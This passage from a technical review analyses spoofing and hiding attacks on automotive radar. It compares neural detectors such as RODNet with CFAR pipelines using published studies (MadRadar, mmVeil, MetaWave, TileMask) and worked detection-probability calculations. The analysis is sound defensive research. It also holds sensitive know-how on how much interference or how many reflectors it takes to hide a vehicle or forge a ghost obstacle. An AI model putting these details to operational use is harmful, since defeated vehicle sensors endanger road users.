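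## The view that networks reject false echoes better

TileMask hides a car by changing the reflection pattern that RODNet relies on. The same reliance could make a network hard to deceive with a spoofed signal. An attacker who wants a ghost car to appear on an empty road has to supply a convincing pattern, and most spoofing devices send back only a single echo. CFAR counts any return that is strong enough relative to its surroundings as a detection, whatever its pattern.

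### A car and a single echo in the radar map

The Fourier transforms turn the echo from one small reflecting point into one narrow peak. A car has many such points, and their peaks add up:

X(d, a) = Σ pᵢ h(d − dᵢ, a − aᵢ)

Here X(d, a) is the value of the map at distance d and angle a, pᵢ is the amplitude of the echo from point i, and dᵢ and aᵢ are that point's distance and angle. The function h is the peak that a single point produces. Its shape depends on the radar, not the object.

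Radar software often tapers the samples of each chirp before the transform so that strong echoes leak less into distant cells. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, attacked a radar that uses a common taper, the Hann window. With this window, an echo centered in a range cell also puts a quarter of its peak power into each adjacent cell and none further out, so a single injected echo fills about three range cells.

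A car fills many more range cells than the injected echo does. The radar in those experiments sweeps 1 GHz, which gives range cells of 0.15 m, so a car 4.5 m long spans about 30 of them. Seen from behind, the car rarely fills them all because its rear hides much of the rest, but the bumper, wheels and underside still return echoes from different distances. CFAR reports a detection for both the car and the injected echo. A network's filters cover many cells at once, so the network can respond strongly to the long, uneven pattern of a car and weakly to an isolated peak.

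Whether a network rejects false echoes depends on its training, and RODNet's training data give some reason for optimism. A lamp post or a drain cover may return a strong echo, but the camera used for labelling shows no road user there, so training penalised the network for reporting one. An isolated injected echo probably resembles a lamp post's echo more than a car's. RODNet also reads several frames together, so a forged pattern has to remain believable as the distance changes.

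### The injected spoof in the TileMask experiments

The most direct evidence comes from the baselines in the TileMask study, in which Zhu and colleagues tested RODNet against a spoofing method that Prateek Nallabolu and Changzhi Li published in 2021. The spoofing device receives the radar's chirps, shifts their frequency and sends them back, so the echo appears at a false distance. If the radar software reports only the strongest reflection in an area, a strong false echo can replace a real object. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the device costs $1,920. It has to stay at a constant distance from the radar.

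With the spoof added, RODNet still detected the parked car in 85% of frames, so the attack success rate was 15%, compared with 93% for the tiled panels. Zhu and colleagues conclude that neural network detection is more robust to this spoof than raw radar measurements are. They attribute this to the real car's reflection pattern, which the injected signal does not change.

The 15% figure may overstate the spoof's success, since RODNet missed the car in about 5% of frames without any attack. Zhu and colleagues also generated the spoofing signal and added it to the signals that the radar had already received, which avoided practical difficulties such as aiming a device at a moving car. The low success rate under conditions that favoured the attacker is evidence that the network resists this spoof.

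But the attack was meant to hide a car, and the claim that networks reject false echoes is mainly about ghosts. The 85% counts every frame in which RODNet reported the car, whether or not it also reported the ghost. A network that reported a ghost car in every frame could have scored the same, and a ghost at close range might trigger emergency braking.

RODNet's final step makes the number even harder to interpret. It deletes any confidence peak too close to a higher one, so a ghost accepted as a car could remove the real car from the list if it were nearby. The low success rate suggests that this seldom happened. The network may have given the ghost a low confidence, or the ghost may have been too far from the car for the deletion rule to apply. The comparison doesn't give the injected echo's position or strength, so its results fit either explanation.

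It also contains no classical detector. All five attacks in the table, including the tiles, target RODNet. The statement about raw radar measurements relies on a description of how the spoof should work, which fits a detector that keeps only the strongest peak in an area. CFAR tests every cell separately and can report both the car and the ghost, unless the ghost falls among the reference cells and raises the threshold for the car. The table therefore doesn't show whether the same signal would have hidden the car from a CFAR pipeline in most frames or in hardly any.

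The two attacks also had unequal chances of success, because Zhu and colleagues optimised their panels with white-box knowledge of the network, whereas the spoof was a fixed method that did not use the network's gradients. Optimisation made even the plain metal boards more effective. An adaptive attacker could tune an injected signal against RODNet in a similar way, and the 15% figure is little guide to how well that would work.

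The reflection pattern may not be the whole explanation. Vennam, Jain and colleagues point out in *mmSpoof*, a later study of frequency-shifting attacks, that the method of Nallabolu and Li controls only the distance of the false object. The frequency shift also changes the object's apparent speed, but the attacker does not choose that speed. RODNet merges maps from several chirps, and differences between chirps carry information about speed, so it could have separated the parked car from the ghost partly because they seemed to move differently. An attacker who also controlled the speed would remove that clue.

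### How much of the pattern a radar can measure

A network can only check a pattern that the sensor resolves. A row of N virtual antennas, spaced half a wavelength apart, separates objects straight ahead if they are at least about 2/N radians apart. For eight antennas this is a quarter of a radian, or 14 degrees. A car 1.8 m wide takes up 5 degrees at a distance of 20 m, so its whole width fits into one angular cell.

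RODNet's radar has eight virtual antennas. Software can draw its maps on a finer angular grid, but the extra cells only interpolate between measurements. For most of the approach from 20 m to 2 m, a car and a single injected echo therefore look much the same along the angular axis, and any difference in shape has to appear along the range axis.

The Delft radar described earlier has an angular resolution of 1.33 degrees, so the same car at 20 m fills about four angular cells. With range cells of 0.15 m, a network would have a grid of about 120 cells covering the car, compared with 30 from the coarse array. At 50 m, the car fills only one or two angular cells even on this radar.

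Range resolution varies just as widely. Vennam and colleagues list short-range, mid-range and long-range settings for a 24 GHz radar. The table compares these settings with the 1 GHz sweep in Ordean and Garcia's experiments and shows how far the peak from a single point extends with a Hann window.

| Radar setting | Range cell | Cells along a 4.5 m car | Length of a single point's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
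| 1 GHz sweep | 0.15 m | 30 | 0.45 m |
| Short range | 0.5 m | 9 | 1.5 m |
| Mid range | 1.0 m | 4 to 5 | 3 m |
| Long range | 1.5 m | 3 | 4.5 m |

At the long-range setting, the peak from a single injected echo is as long as a car. A network given such a map has almost no shape information and would have to rely on strength, speed and how these change from frame to frame. Motorway driving depends on long-range detection, and a sudden phantom obstacle is particularly dangerous there.

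Small road users cause a similar problem even at high resolution. With a 1 GHz sweep, a single point produces a peak 45 cm long, close to the depth of a human body. A pedestrian 50 cm wide takes up about 1.4 degrees at 20 m, roughly one angular cell of the Delft radar. An attacker may therefore need only one echo to forge a standing pedestrian. A walking pedestrian is harder to imitate because the limbs swing. The argument from the reflection pattern is strongest for a large vehicle at close range, seen by a radar with many antennas and a wide sweep.

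### Forgeries with more than one point

The obvious reply for an attacker is to forge a better object. Vennam and colleagues made progress on this with a device that receives the radar's chirps and returns them with a shifted frequency, as Nallabolu and Li did, but controls speed as well as distance. Like the tiled panels, the device returns the radar's own signal and so avoids the timing problem. A shift of δ changes the apparent distance and speed by

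Δd = cδ/2S and Δv = cδ/2f₀

where S is the slope of the chirp and f₀ the frequency at which it starts. A single shift changes both quantities, so at first sight the attacker cannot choose them independently. But speeds beyond the radar's limit wrap around. In one configuration of the 24 GHz radar that Vennam and colleagues attacked, increasing the shift by 4 kHz takes the apparent speed once through its full range of 25 m/s and back to where it started. The same increase moves the ghost by only about 30 cm. The attacker can set the distance with a coarse adjustment and the speed with a fine one.

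A believable ghost must also have the right strength for its apparent distance. The power of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a car at 5 m returns about 2,400 times as much power as the same car at 35 m. Vennam and colleagues placed a car with their device at 35 m and created ghosts at 25, 15 and 5 m, raising the gain for each closer ghost. Adjusting the gain this way defeats a simple check that compares an object's strength with its distance.

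In tests with a moving car, the median error was 1.8% in distance and 2.7% in speed, and the ghosts appeared at distances of more than 100 m. Vennam and colleagues subtract such errors from 100% and call the result a success rate. Their median of 98% for distance measures how accurately they placed the ghost, not how often a detector would accept it as a vehicle.

Vennam and colleagues attacked a commercial radar with one active transmitter and eight receivers, which used Fourier transforms and no learned detector. It swept about 250 MHz, so its range cells were 0.6 m long and a real car would have spanned seven or eight of them. The attacking device could only place the ghost on its own bearing. Vennam and colleagues concede that a high-resolution imaging radar with advanced perception software could recognise that such detections do not come from a real object, though they expect the attack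 would still degrade the system. The concession supports the case for networks, particularly because they had reason to want their attack to work, but they did not test such a system.

*Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) also describes a ghost with matching distance and speed, but the attacker reached the radar through a cable. Ordean and Garcia worked wirelessly at 77 GHz and created several false objects at once, one for each transmitting antenna. The objects all appear at the same distance but at different angles, which depend on where the attacker places the antennas.

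That still falls short of forging a car. The victim radar in these experiments had 16 receiving channels and could resolve about 7 degrees, so at 20 m two false points would have to be 2.5 m apart to appear separately, which is more than the width of a car. All the points also share one range cell, so the group has no depth, the dimension in which a car's pattern is easiest to measure. Ordean and Garcia evaluated the attack with CA-CFAR and OS-CFAR at 4 m, so their results provide no evidence of how a network would respond.

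A forger could add depth to a false target by sending back several copies of the chirp, each with its own shift and strength. The copies would add up in the receiver just as echoes from different parts of a car do. Some earlier devices produced multiple echoes unintentionally. According to Vennam and colleagues, reflecting tags that modulate the signal with a square wave create harmonics, which appear on the radar as several equally spaced objects instead of one. A single device can therefore fill many range cells, although such a regular row would not look like a car. Controlling the strength of each echo requires engineering but no new physics.

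The copy would not have to be perfect either, because a useful network has to recognise many makes of car from many angles and so must tolerate a good deal of variation in the pattern. According to Zhu and colleagues, RODNet relies mainly on a few strong echoes from a car, so a forger may be able to leave out the rest. A hiding attack does not prove that those few echoes are enough, however, because removing an important echo can make a network miss a car even if that echo alone would not make it report one.

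The 2026 attack by Kortz and colleagues is designed to copy a complete reflection pattern using a metasurface, a flat panel of small elements that can each switch the phase of the wave they reflect. They measured the reflections of three objects: a cardboard sheet with metallic tape in the shape of an X, another with a Y, and an irregular metal object. They then searched for panel settings that would produce the same reflections at seven neighbouring antennas. This black-box attack requires no knowledge of the model's internals or the sensor's settings.

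The copies' error was 1.2% to 3.1% of the signal's power. The two most similar real objects, the X and the Y, differed by 7.6%, so each copy was closer to its original than to any other object. This remained true when Kortz and colleagues moved the panel and the objects over a distance of 44 cm without changing the settings.

A perfect copy would deceive any network, but the sensor in this experiment was far coarser than a car radar. It used Wi-Fi frequencies and a bandwidth of 20 MHz. A radar with that bandwidth would have range cells 7.5 m long, longer than most cars, while a radar that sweeps 1 GHz has 50 times the bandwidth. Kortz and colleagues report that their copies become less accurate as the number of values to reproduce grows. They recommend measuring at more frequencies and with more antennas, and checking the measurements for consistency. A modern imaging radar would be much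 harder to deceive than the Wi-Fi receiver.

They also tested forged signals on a neural network trained only on genuine Wi-Fi measurements to recognise five human activities, such as walking, waving and sitting down. The network classified 92% of genuine test recordings correctly. When the attacker calibrated the metasurface with an eavesdropping antenna, the network assigned 58% of the forgeries to the intended activity. When the attacker could only practise on a replica of the room, the figure was 34%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

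Training on genuine data alone thus failed to protect the network against many of the forgeries. The network had to assign every recording to one of the five activities and could not answer that it matched none of them, so the other 42% or 66% cannot be counted as rejected. A car detector can report nothing, so it might reject more. The attackers in the replica test also had little good material to copy, since the network recognised only 47% of the genuine movements they had recorded for that purpose.

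### Training networks on false echoes

No equivalent test appears to exist for car radar. In such a test, an attacker would add a ghost car to an empty road, and researchers would count how often a learned detector reported it. The nearest substitute is research on ghosts that arise without an attacker. Radar waves at 77 GHz bounce off walls and guardrails much as light bounces off a mirror, so the radar may show a second object where the mirror image would be.

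Suppose a car is 20 m straight ahead and a guardrail runs parallel to the road, 3 m to one side. The car's mirror image lies 6 m to that side. If the radar wave reflects off the guardrail on both the way out and the way back, a ghost appears 20.9 m away at an angle of 17 degrees. If the wave goes out directly and reflects off the guardrail only on the way back, the ghost appears at the same angle but 20.4 m away.

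*Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) trained the network PointNet++ to separate mirror objects, or ghosts, from real objects and the background. The network works directly on radar point clouds, without other sensors. In one recorded scene, a reflective wall produces ghosts of a cyclist. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) provides recordings for the same purpose and presents a network that also groups the points into individual objects.

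These networks need a different clue from the one in the spoofing argument. A mirrored car consists of real echoes from a real car, so it has a car-like reflection pattern spread over many cells, and a network that checked only for such a pattern could easily accept it. To reject it, the network has to use the surroundings, such as the wall and the original object on the other side. A ghost from a spoofing device may have neither, so success with mirror images does not imply success against an attacker. It does show that researchers can train a network on labelled examples of false objects, which they cannot do with a fixed threshold.

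*Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (2026) applies this idea to deliberate spoofing, using a trained detector for vehicles that use the same radio signals for sensing and communication. The detector only classifies signals as legitimate or as coming from an attack with a metasurface, and does not detect cars or pedestrians. It recognised 9,909 of 10,000 spoofed test samples and raised false alarms on 42 of 10,000 legitimate ones.

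These near-perfect results come from a test in which half of the samples were attacks, whereas nearly all signals on the road would be legitimate. If one sample in a thousand came from an attacker, only about 19% of alarms would be justified at the same error rates. If a car checked ten samples a second and the errors were independent, a false alarm would occur about every 24 seconds. A car could require several alarms in a row before it acted, but this would help less if errors persisted from one sample to the next. The test also doesn't show how well the detector would handle an adaptive attacker who designs the false signal to get past it.

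A radar system can reject false objects without training. Kweon and Monga (2026), in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, look for mirror ghosts by comparing the direction in which a wave left the radar with the direction from which it returned. The two agree for a direct echo. In the guardrail example, a wave that goes out directly and returns by way of the rail leaves at 0 degrees and arrives at 17, which reveals the ghost. An earlier method of this kind worked less well when the signal was weak. Kweon and Monga added a mathematical constraint based on how such reflections behave, which improved the estimates in numerical experiments, especially for weak signals.

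The check has an important weakness against attackers. A device on the car in front receives the radar's chirps and sends them back along the same line, so the two directions agree. A ghost from Vennam and colleagues' device would therefore probably pass.

Hand-designed software can also check the reflection pattern itself. *Gamma-Based Statistical Modeling for Extended Target Detection in mmWave Automotive Radar* (2025) presents a statistical detector that moves across the range-Doppler map, tests a whole segment at a time for the spread of echoes that a large object produces, and merges repeated detections of the same object. The paper acknowledges that deep networks detect objects much better than classical signal processing. It criticizes them because developers typically design them for controlled environments, their decisions are hard to explain, and they require a lot of computation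 for the small processors in car radars.

This detector is designed to find large vehicles more reliably, not to stop spoofing. But a single injected echo would lack the spread it tests for, just as it lacks the pattern a network learns. Much of the advantage claimed for networks may therefore come from examining many cells together, which doesn't require a network.

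## How attackers exploit the fixed rules of CFAR and clustering

CFAR has no trained weights, so an attacker cannot search it for weak points the way TileMask searched RODNet. Hand-designed detection is not necessarily safer, though, because textbooks give the full CFAR rule. An attacker who knows the number of reference cells and the intended false alarm rate can calculate how much interference it takes to hide a target.

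### What CFAR guarantees

The calculation needs a model of the target. The usual choice is a Swerling 1 target, whose echo fluctuates because the reflections from its different parts sometimes add up and sometimes cancel. Its power has an exponential distribution, like that of the noise but with a higher mean. Let S be the ratio of the target's mean power to the noise power. The lecture notes in Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* derive the probability that CA-CFAR detects such a target:

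P = (1 + α/(N(1 + S)))^(−N)

N is again the number of reference cells and α the multiplier. With the noise power set to 1, the fluctuating echo exceeds a fixed threshold with probability exp(−threshold/(1 + S)). The actual threshold is random because it depends on the noise in the reference cells. Averaging over that noise gives a factor of 1/(1 + α/(N(1 + S))) for each reference cell, and multiplying the N factors gives the formula. When S = 0, there is no target, and the formula gives the false alarm probability.

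With 16 reference cells and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, α is 12.45. A target 20 dB above the noise has S = 100, so the radar detects it with probability

(1 + 12.45/(16 × 101))^(−16) ≈ 0.88

The remaining 12% are occasions when the fluctuating echo happens to be weak. Now suppose that an attacker transmits interference that raises the background in this part of the map by 15 dB, a factor of about 32. The target's echo is as strong as before, but S drops from 100 to about 3.2, and the detection probability becomes

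(1 + 12.45/(16 × 4.16))^(−16) ≈ 0.06

The false alarm rate stays at 1 in 10,000 because the threshold rises with the interference. Purdue University's notes show that the noise power cancels out of the false alarm formula. An engineer who monitored the number of false alarms would notice nothing unusual while the radar missed the target 94% of the time.

This example assumes that the interference behaves like extra receiver noise, with the same mean power in the cell under test and in every reference cell, but the power of real attack signals is spread less evenly across these cells.

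CFAR guarantees a false-alarm rate but not a detection rate. According to Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, engineers developed such detectors from the 1960s onwards and accepted some loss of detection in return for a predictable number of false alarms. Too many false alarms can confuse operators and cause them to miss real targets. The trade-off makes sense against weather and thermal noise, because no attacker controls where they appear. *Fourth-Order Co-Channel Interference-Aware OFDM-ISAC Sensing in Cluttered Environments* (2026), a study of systems that combine radar sensing with communication, still uses the CFAR multiplier to set its thresholds.

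CFAR keeps the false alarm rate at its design value only when the background is uniform. Weinberg simulated a boundary between weak and strong clutter moving across a window of 32 reference cells. While strong clutter filled part of the first half, the false alarm rate fell below its design value. Once the boundary passed the middle, the cell under test also contained strong clutter, and the rate jumped above the design value. It then returned to that value as strong clutter filled the rest of the window.

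In the 16-cell example, if the cell under test and half of the reference cells lie in clutter 15 dB stronger than in the other half, the false alarm rate rises from 1 to about 82 in 10,000. An attacker could use such a clutter edge to create false detections without imitating any object.

The noise must also have the distribution the designer assumed. In a software example, MathWorks' *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* measured 9.4 false alarms per 10,000 trials in pure noise, against a design value of 10. When the software combined ten pulses before detection, the automatic threshold no longer gave the intended rate.

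### MadRadar's attacks on an unknown radar

An attacker on the road must match the radar's chirps to place interference in the right cells of the map. Hunt and colleagues designed MadRadar to do this without knowing the radar's settings in advance (a black-box attack). The attacker still has to know the positions and speeds of the victim and the target vehicle.

MadRadar first records how the frequency of the radar's signal changes over time, fits a straight line to each chirp to find its slope, and works out the spacing of chirps and frames. Averaging over about six frames makes the estimates accurate enough to predict when the next frame will begin. In 200 simulated radar configurations, 95% of these predictions were good enough to place a false echo within 2 m of its intended distance.

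In a ghost attack, the device transmits chirps with the same slope as the radar's. Their delay sets the ghost's distance, and a steady phase change from chirp to chirp sets its speed. The device also adjusts the signal strength to suit the distance and moves the ghost from frame to frame.

The ghost appears in the range-Doppler map as a peak much like that of a real vehicle. CFAR compares the peak with the weaker signal in the surrounding cells and accepts it. Because the peak spreads over several neighbouring cells, it produces a dense group of points, which DBSCAN reports as an object. None of these steps checks whether the peak has the reflection pattern of a car.

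The hiding attack starts with a ghost at the same distance and speed as the real vehicle. The attacker transmits chirps with a slightly wrong slope, which smears the ghost over an extra 1 to 3 m of distance, and varies the phase step, which smears it over neighbouring speeds. The resulting clutter around the vehicle raises the CFAR threshold there, so the vehicle's echo falls below the threshold even though its power is unchanged.

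CFAR doesn't detect the patch either, provided the patch's power is even enough. Suppose every cell of the patch has power P, and the patch fills n of the 16 reference cells around one of its own cells. The threshold for that cell is then at least 12.45 × nP/16, or 0.78nP. Two filled reference cells are enough to raise the threshold to 1.56P, above the cell's own power P, so the cell fails the test. A patch that extends beyond the guard cells therefore masks both itself and the vehicle, and DBSCAN receives no points to group.

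An attacker can make a whole object disappear by suppressing only some of its points, because DBSCAN discards points that are too sparse to form a cluster. Suppose a car fills five cells and DBSCAN needs at least three points to form a cluster. If CFAR detects each cell independently with probability 0.88, at least three points pass in 99% of frames. If that probability falls to 0.28, at least three pass in 14% of frames, and at 0.06, in about 0.2%. Echoes from neighbouring cells are rarely independent, so the real drop would be less sharp.

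DBSCAN also links core points into chains, so false points in the gap between a car and a guardrail could in principle cause it to merge the two into one object. Hunt and colleagues did not test this attack.

A translation attack combined the hiding and ghost signals. A driver-assistance system might then respond to a car that seems to be approaching when the real one is driving away.

Existing protections against interference from other radars would probably not help. Hunt and colleagues say that most of them detect disturbances in the raw signal over time and blank out the affected samples, but the hiding signal looks like an ordinary echo at that stage. They also argue that a monitor of the map's overall noise level would be unlikely to detect a small patch. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiments did not include such protections.

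### Results in simulation and on the road

Hunt and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations with four radar configurations, with range cells from 5 cm to 7.5 m. The victim used CA-CFAR and DBSCAN. More than 90% of 500 attacked frames contained a successful ghost. For a radar sweeping about 1 GHz, 90% of the successful ghosts were within 1.28 m of the intended distance and 0.04 m/s of the intended speed. For the radar with the finest cells, the average distance error was much larger, at 4.29 m, because a few ghosts appeared far from their intended positions.

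In a separate set of simulations, the probability that the radars reported a false object without an attack was below 5% in every configuration. The ghost attack raised this probability significantly, regardless of the real vehicle's position.

The hiding attack depended more on distance. With the attacker 75 m from the radar, the detection probability fell steeply for vehicles more than about 25 m away. At about 25 m, the attacker's signal and the vehicle's echo arrive with roughly equal power, and closer vehicles return too strong an echo to hide. A car braking at 7 m/s² can stop from 65 km/h within 25 m but needs about 55 m from 100 km/h, so this attack would be most dangerous at higher speeds. A stronger transmitter would presumably hide closer vehicles too.

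The simulations counted a vehicle as hidden in any frame where the radar reported nothing within three cells of the vehicle's true distance and speed. The radar could still report a false detection elsewhere in that frame.

The physical experiments used software-defined radios, general-purpose devices whose signals a computer controls. There were 500 trials of estimating the radar's settings and 100 of placing a ghost. In 90% of the ghost trials, the ghost appeared within 9.67 m of the intended distance and 1.80 m/s of the intended speed. That distance error is less than two of the victim radar's 6 m range cells.

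Hunt and colleagues then attacked the radar while it observed real vehicles. In one test, a car drove away from a stationary radar at about 9 m/s. The radar stopped detecting the car as soon as the hiding attack began, when the car was about 50 m away. In another test, the radar lost the departing car and showed a ghost approaching at 10 m/s instead. A third test put attacker and victim in separate moving vehicles. The radar missed the attacker's car and reported an approaching ghost, then detected the real car again when the attack ended.

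One possible defence is to make the radar's timing unpredictable. Hunt and colleagues gave each frame a random time shift with a standard deviation of one microsecond. A shift of that size moves a false echo by about 150 m, so the ghost attack lost its accuracy. MadRadar then detected the randomisation and spread its clutter over about 1,000 m of distance and 200 m/s of speed, which hid the car again. This adaptive attack resembles the worked example, in which interference raises the whole background. A monitor of the overall noise level would probably detect it more easily than a small patch of clutter.

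Because of hardware limits, the prototype worked at 1.5 GHz instead of the 77 GHz of a real car radar and swept only 25 MHz, so a whole car fits into one of its range cells. The simulations included fine range cells but gave each vehicle a single reflecting strength, which suggests that they modelled it as one point. Neither experiment therefore shows how well the attack would hide the long, uneven echo of a car from a high-resolution radar.

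The attacker also cannot choose the angle at which an object appears or vanishes. Hunt and colleagues assume that the attacker is already in the direction where the false object should appear or the real one should vanish. The victim radar's processing ends with DBSCAN, so the results do not show whether a tracker would reject the false object or keep following the hidden car through missing detections.

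### When OS-CFAR resists and when it fails

All of these experiments used CA-CFAR. Hunt and colleagues expect their hiding attack to extend to OS-CFAR but leave the test to future work. The detection formulas suggest that the result would depend on how many reference cells the attacker fills.

The table extends the worked example, using the exponential model from Weinberg's formulas. The target is 20 dB above the noise, and both detectors have 16 reference cells and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. OS-CFAR uses the twelfth-smallest value with a multiplier of about 11.1. Each filled cell contains a fluctuating echo with the same average power as the target. The last row shows the uniform interference described earlier.

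| Interference | Detection by CA-CFAR | Detection by OS-CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 87% |
| 1 reference cell filled | 50% | 85% |
| 2 reference cells filled | 28% | 83% |
| 4 reference cells filled | 9% | 73% |
| 5 reference cells filled | 5% | 29% |
| 8 reference cells filled | 1% | 2% |
| Whole background raised by 15 dB | 6% | 5% |

A single reference cell containing an echo as strong as the target's nearly halves the detection probability of CA-CFAR. Such a cell contributes a factor of 0.56 to the probability, compared with 0.99 for an empty cell. Four such cells together contribute a factor of about 0.1. In the terminology of Purdue University's notes, the average of the reference cells has a breakdown value of zero, meaning that an arbitrarily strong echo in one cell can make the average arbitrarily large.

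For OS-CFAR, the sharp drop comes when a fifth cell is filled, because one of the strong echoes then usually ranks twelfth and sets the threshold.

A designer can choose a lower rank to tolerate more interference, but Weinberg's curves show that a lower rank detects fewer targets when there is no interference. He suggests choosing the rank based on how many interfering targets the designer expects. This works for traffic, where the number of strong reflectors near a car is naturally limited, but an attacker who knows the rank can create more interfering targets than it tolerates.

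OS-CFAR has no advantage against a uniformly raised background, because every value it sorts is high. MadRadar's wide version would therefore probably defeat OS-CFAR as well. Whether its small patch would do so depends on how much of the reference window the patch covers.

More elaborate thresholds still perform worse in crowded scenes. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) presents a detector for maps in which energy from strong targets leaks into other cells. In its simulations, detection generally fell for every algorithm tested as the number of targets grew. The new detector produced fewer false alarms than the others, but in the most crowded scenes it detected slightly fewer targets than the best of them.

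### Hiding an intruder with rotating reflectors

An attacker can also fill reference cells without a transmitter. In *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025) hid people and robots from an intrusion-detection radar. Their attack, mmVeil, uses metal reflectors and a motor that together cost less than $100. It is a white-box attack, since the attacker knows the radar's position, resolution and CFAR settings.

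In a first test of the principle, a person walked towards the radar holding a metal plate on a rod, off to one side so that it did not block the person's echo. CA-CFAR missed the person. Akinwale and colleagues then replaced the values in the plate's cells of the recorded map with those of nearby empty cells and ran CFAR again. This time it detected the person, which shows that the plate had worked by raising the threshold.

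The plate was still a strong moving reflector that the radar could detect. mmVeil therefore uses a rotating ring of reflectors on the intruder. At any moment, each reflector has a slightly different distance and speed, so the reflectors appear in different cells around the intruder and can raise the threshold for both the intruder and one another.

The CA-CFAR formula gives the number of equally strong reflectors needed to hide another reflector. These experiments use 56 reference cells for each tested cell and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. With these settings, each reflector in a reference cell raises the threshold by about 23% of its own power. Four reflectors raise it by 91% of the tested reflector's power, which is not quite enough to hide it, and five raise it by 114%, which is enough.

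In the main outdoor test, a robot carrying 15 reflectors drove toward the radar, starting 15 m away and stopping at 10 m. A frame counted as a success only if CFAR found no moving object anywhere in the map. The attack succeeded in 44.2% of frames over ten runs. Without the reflectors, the radar detected the robot in every frame. In a corridor, the success rate fell to 34%, perhaps because wall reflections blurred the exact pattern of distances and speeds that the attack requires.

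People were harder to hide, with a success rate of 14.8% for a walking person. Akinwale and colleagues attribute this to the body's stronger echo and to limbs moving at different speeds. A piece of absorbing foam on the chest raised the rate to 39.3%. These figures are weak evidence of how well the method would hide a car, which has an even larger echo and would be harder to surround with reflectors.

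Even with the robot, the attack succeeded in 44% of frames, so the radar, which recorded 40 frames a second, would still detect something moving in about 22 of them. A security system that raised an alarm after a few detections would probably notice the intruder, unless the attack succeeded in long runs of consecutive frames.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the radar's settings, ranging from 0 to 46% across 15 combinations of distance and speed resolution. Akinwale and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which settings are vulnerable and recommend testing each one before use.

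They also tried other versions of CFAR. Greatest-of CFAR averages the reference cells on each side of the cell under test and uses the higher average, while smallest-of CFAR uses the lower one. According to Purdue University's notes, the smallest-of version copes well with interfering targets, but it was slightly more vulnerable to mmVeil than CA-CFAR. Akinwale and colleagues attribute this to each average using fewer reference cells. The ring also puts reflectors on both sides of the intruder, so their reflections may have raised both averages.

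OS-CFAR did much better, and a version that sets its threshold from the median of the reference cells almost cancelled the attack. To control the median of 56 cells, an attacker has to fill about half of them, which 15 reflectors cannot do if each fills only one. Akinwale and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated arrangement might reach enough cells. The experiment supports the claim in the middle rows of the table above that OS-CFAR resists a limited number of strong echoes. Akinwale and colleagues did not test the smooth, wide clutter that MadRadar can transmit.

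The TileMask study left open whether its panels would hide a car from a classical detector. Akinwale and colleagues state that TileMask is not effective against systems without a neural network, because it was designed to target networks, but they give no measurement to support this.

### MetaWave's passive tags

Some passive attacks change the target's own echo without changing the detection threshold. *MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses tags made from three inexpensive materials. Absorbing foam weakens an echo, tin foil strengthens it, and a grid of copper wires changes the wave's polarisation (the direction in which its electric field oscillates). A simulator searches for the material, shape, size and position that best produce the desired error. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as black-box because the attacker doesn't know the details of the detection algorithm, although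 the search requires the radar's frequency and bandwidth.

The foam's absorption weakens a reflection by 20 dB. If the foam covered the whole of a target 20 dB above the noise, S would fall from 100 to 1 while the threshold stayed the same. By the earlier formula, CA-CFAR would then detect the target with a probability of about 0.5%.

Chen and colleagues tested the tags on a 24 GHz radar in 20 indoor and outdoor environments. Single attempts succeeded 97% of the time against distance measurements, 96% against angle and 91% against speed. These rates include attacks that only shifted a reading, by more than 0.9 m in distance, 10 degrees in angle or 0.19 m/s in speed, so they do not show how often objects vanished or appeared.

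In tests of specific situations, tags hid a rock 3 m in front of the radar in 88% of cases and an intruder near a fence in 93%. When a tag disguised as a house rental sign stood beside a road, the radar reported the sign and missed a pedestrian walking in front of the radar in 89% of cases. A foil tag hanging from a drone created an obstacle about 1.5 m in front of the radar in 95% of cases.

Fewer than 5% of attacks on distance and angle succeeded when Chen and colleagues placed the tags by hand, compared with more than 99% when they used the simulator to optimise the placement. Optimisation can thus make an attack on classical measurements far more effective, as it did for TileMask's attack on a network.

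There is little evidence about CFAR itself. Chen and colleagues applied a standard CFAR detector to the distance measurements and report that it missed the object in a hiding attack and detected a false one in a ghost attack. They do not give success rates for this test or specify the CFAR version or settings. Their main results come from simpler measurement algorithms.

The ghost result is also unsurprising, because a foil tag under a drone is a real reflector at the reported position. The absorbing tags would also weaken the input to a neural network. MetaWave therefore shows that cheap materials can deceive a radar, but it provides less evidence of a weakness specific to CFAR than MadRadar and mmVeil do.

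### Could a network recognise the clutter?

The clutter that hides a vehicle from CFAR is easy to see in the range-Doppler map. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a deep neural network could detect it, but they say this would require a lot of computation and that they knew of no commercial radar that used one. Akinwale and colleagues make a similar suggestion about mmVeil, since their intruders remained easy to detect in the map despite the reflectors. They also warn about the computation and data collection required. Neither group built or tested such a network.

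The cost matters most to a manufacturer who would have to add a network to a classical radar. Manufacturers whose learned pipeline already processes the range-Doppler map incur much of this cost anyway.

Recognising the clutter is also easier than finding the vehicle behind it. A network might learn that a smooth patch in the map signals an attack and warn the driver, but still be unable to tell whether a car is there. In the worked example, the target is still about three times as strong as the raised background, so a network could perhaps recover it by combining many cells and several frames. An adaptive attacker could respond by strengthening the interference or shaping the clutter to mislead the network.

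The closest existing test is Zhu and colleagues' injected-signal attack on RODNet, but it added a separate false echo rather than surrounding the car with clutter as MadRadar does. A useful experiment would test CA-CFAR, OS-CFAR and a network that takes the full map as input on the same recordings, with MadRadar's hiding signal added. A network that receives only CFAR detections would be of little help, because a successful hiding attack removes those detections before they reach the network.

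## What tracking and the physics of motion can filter out

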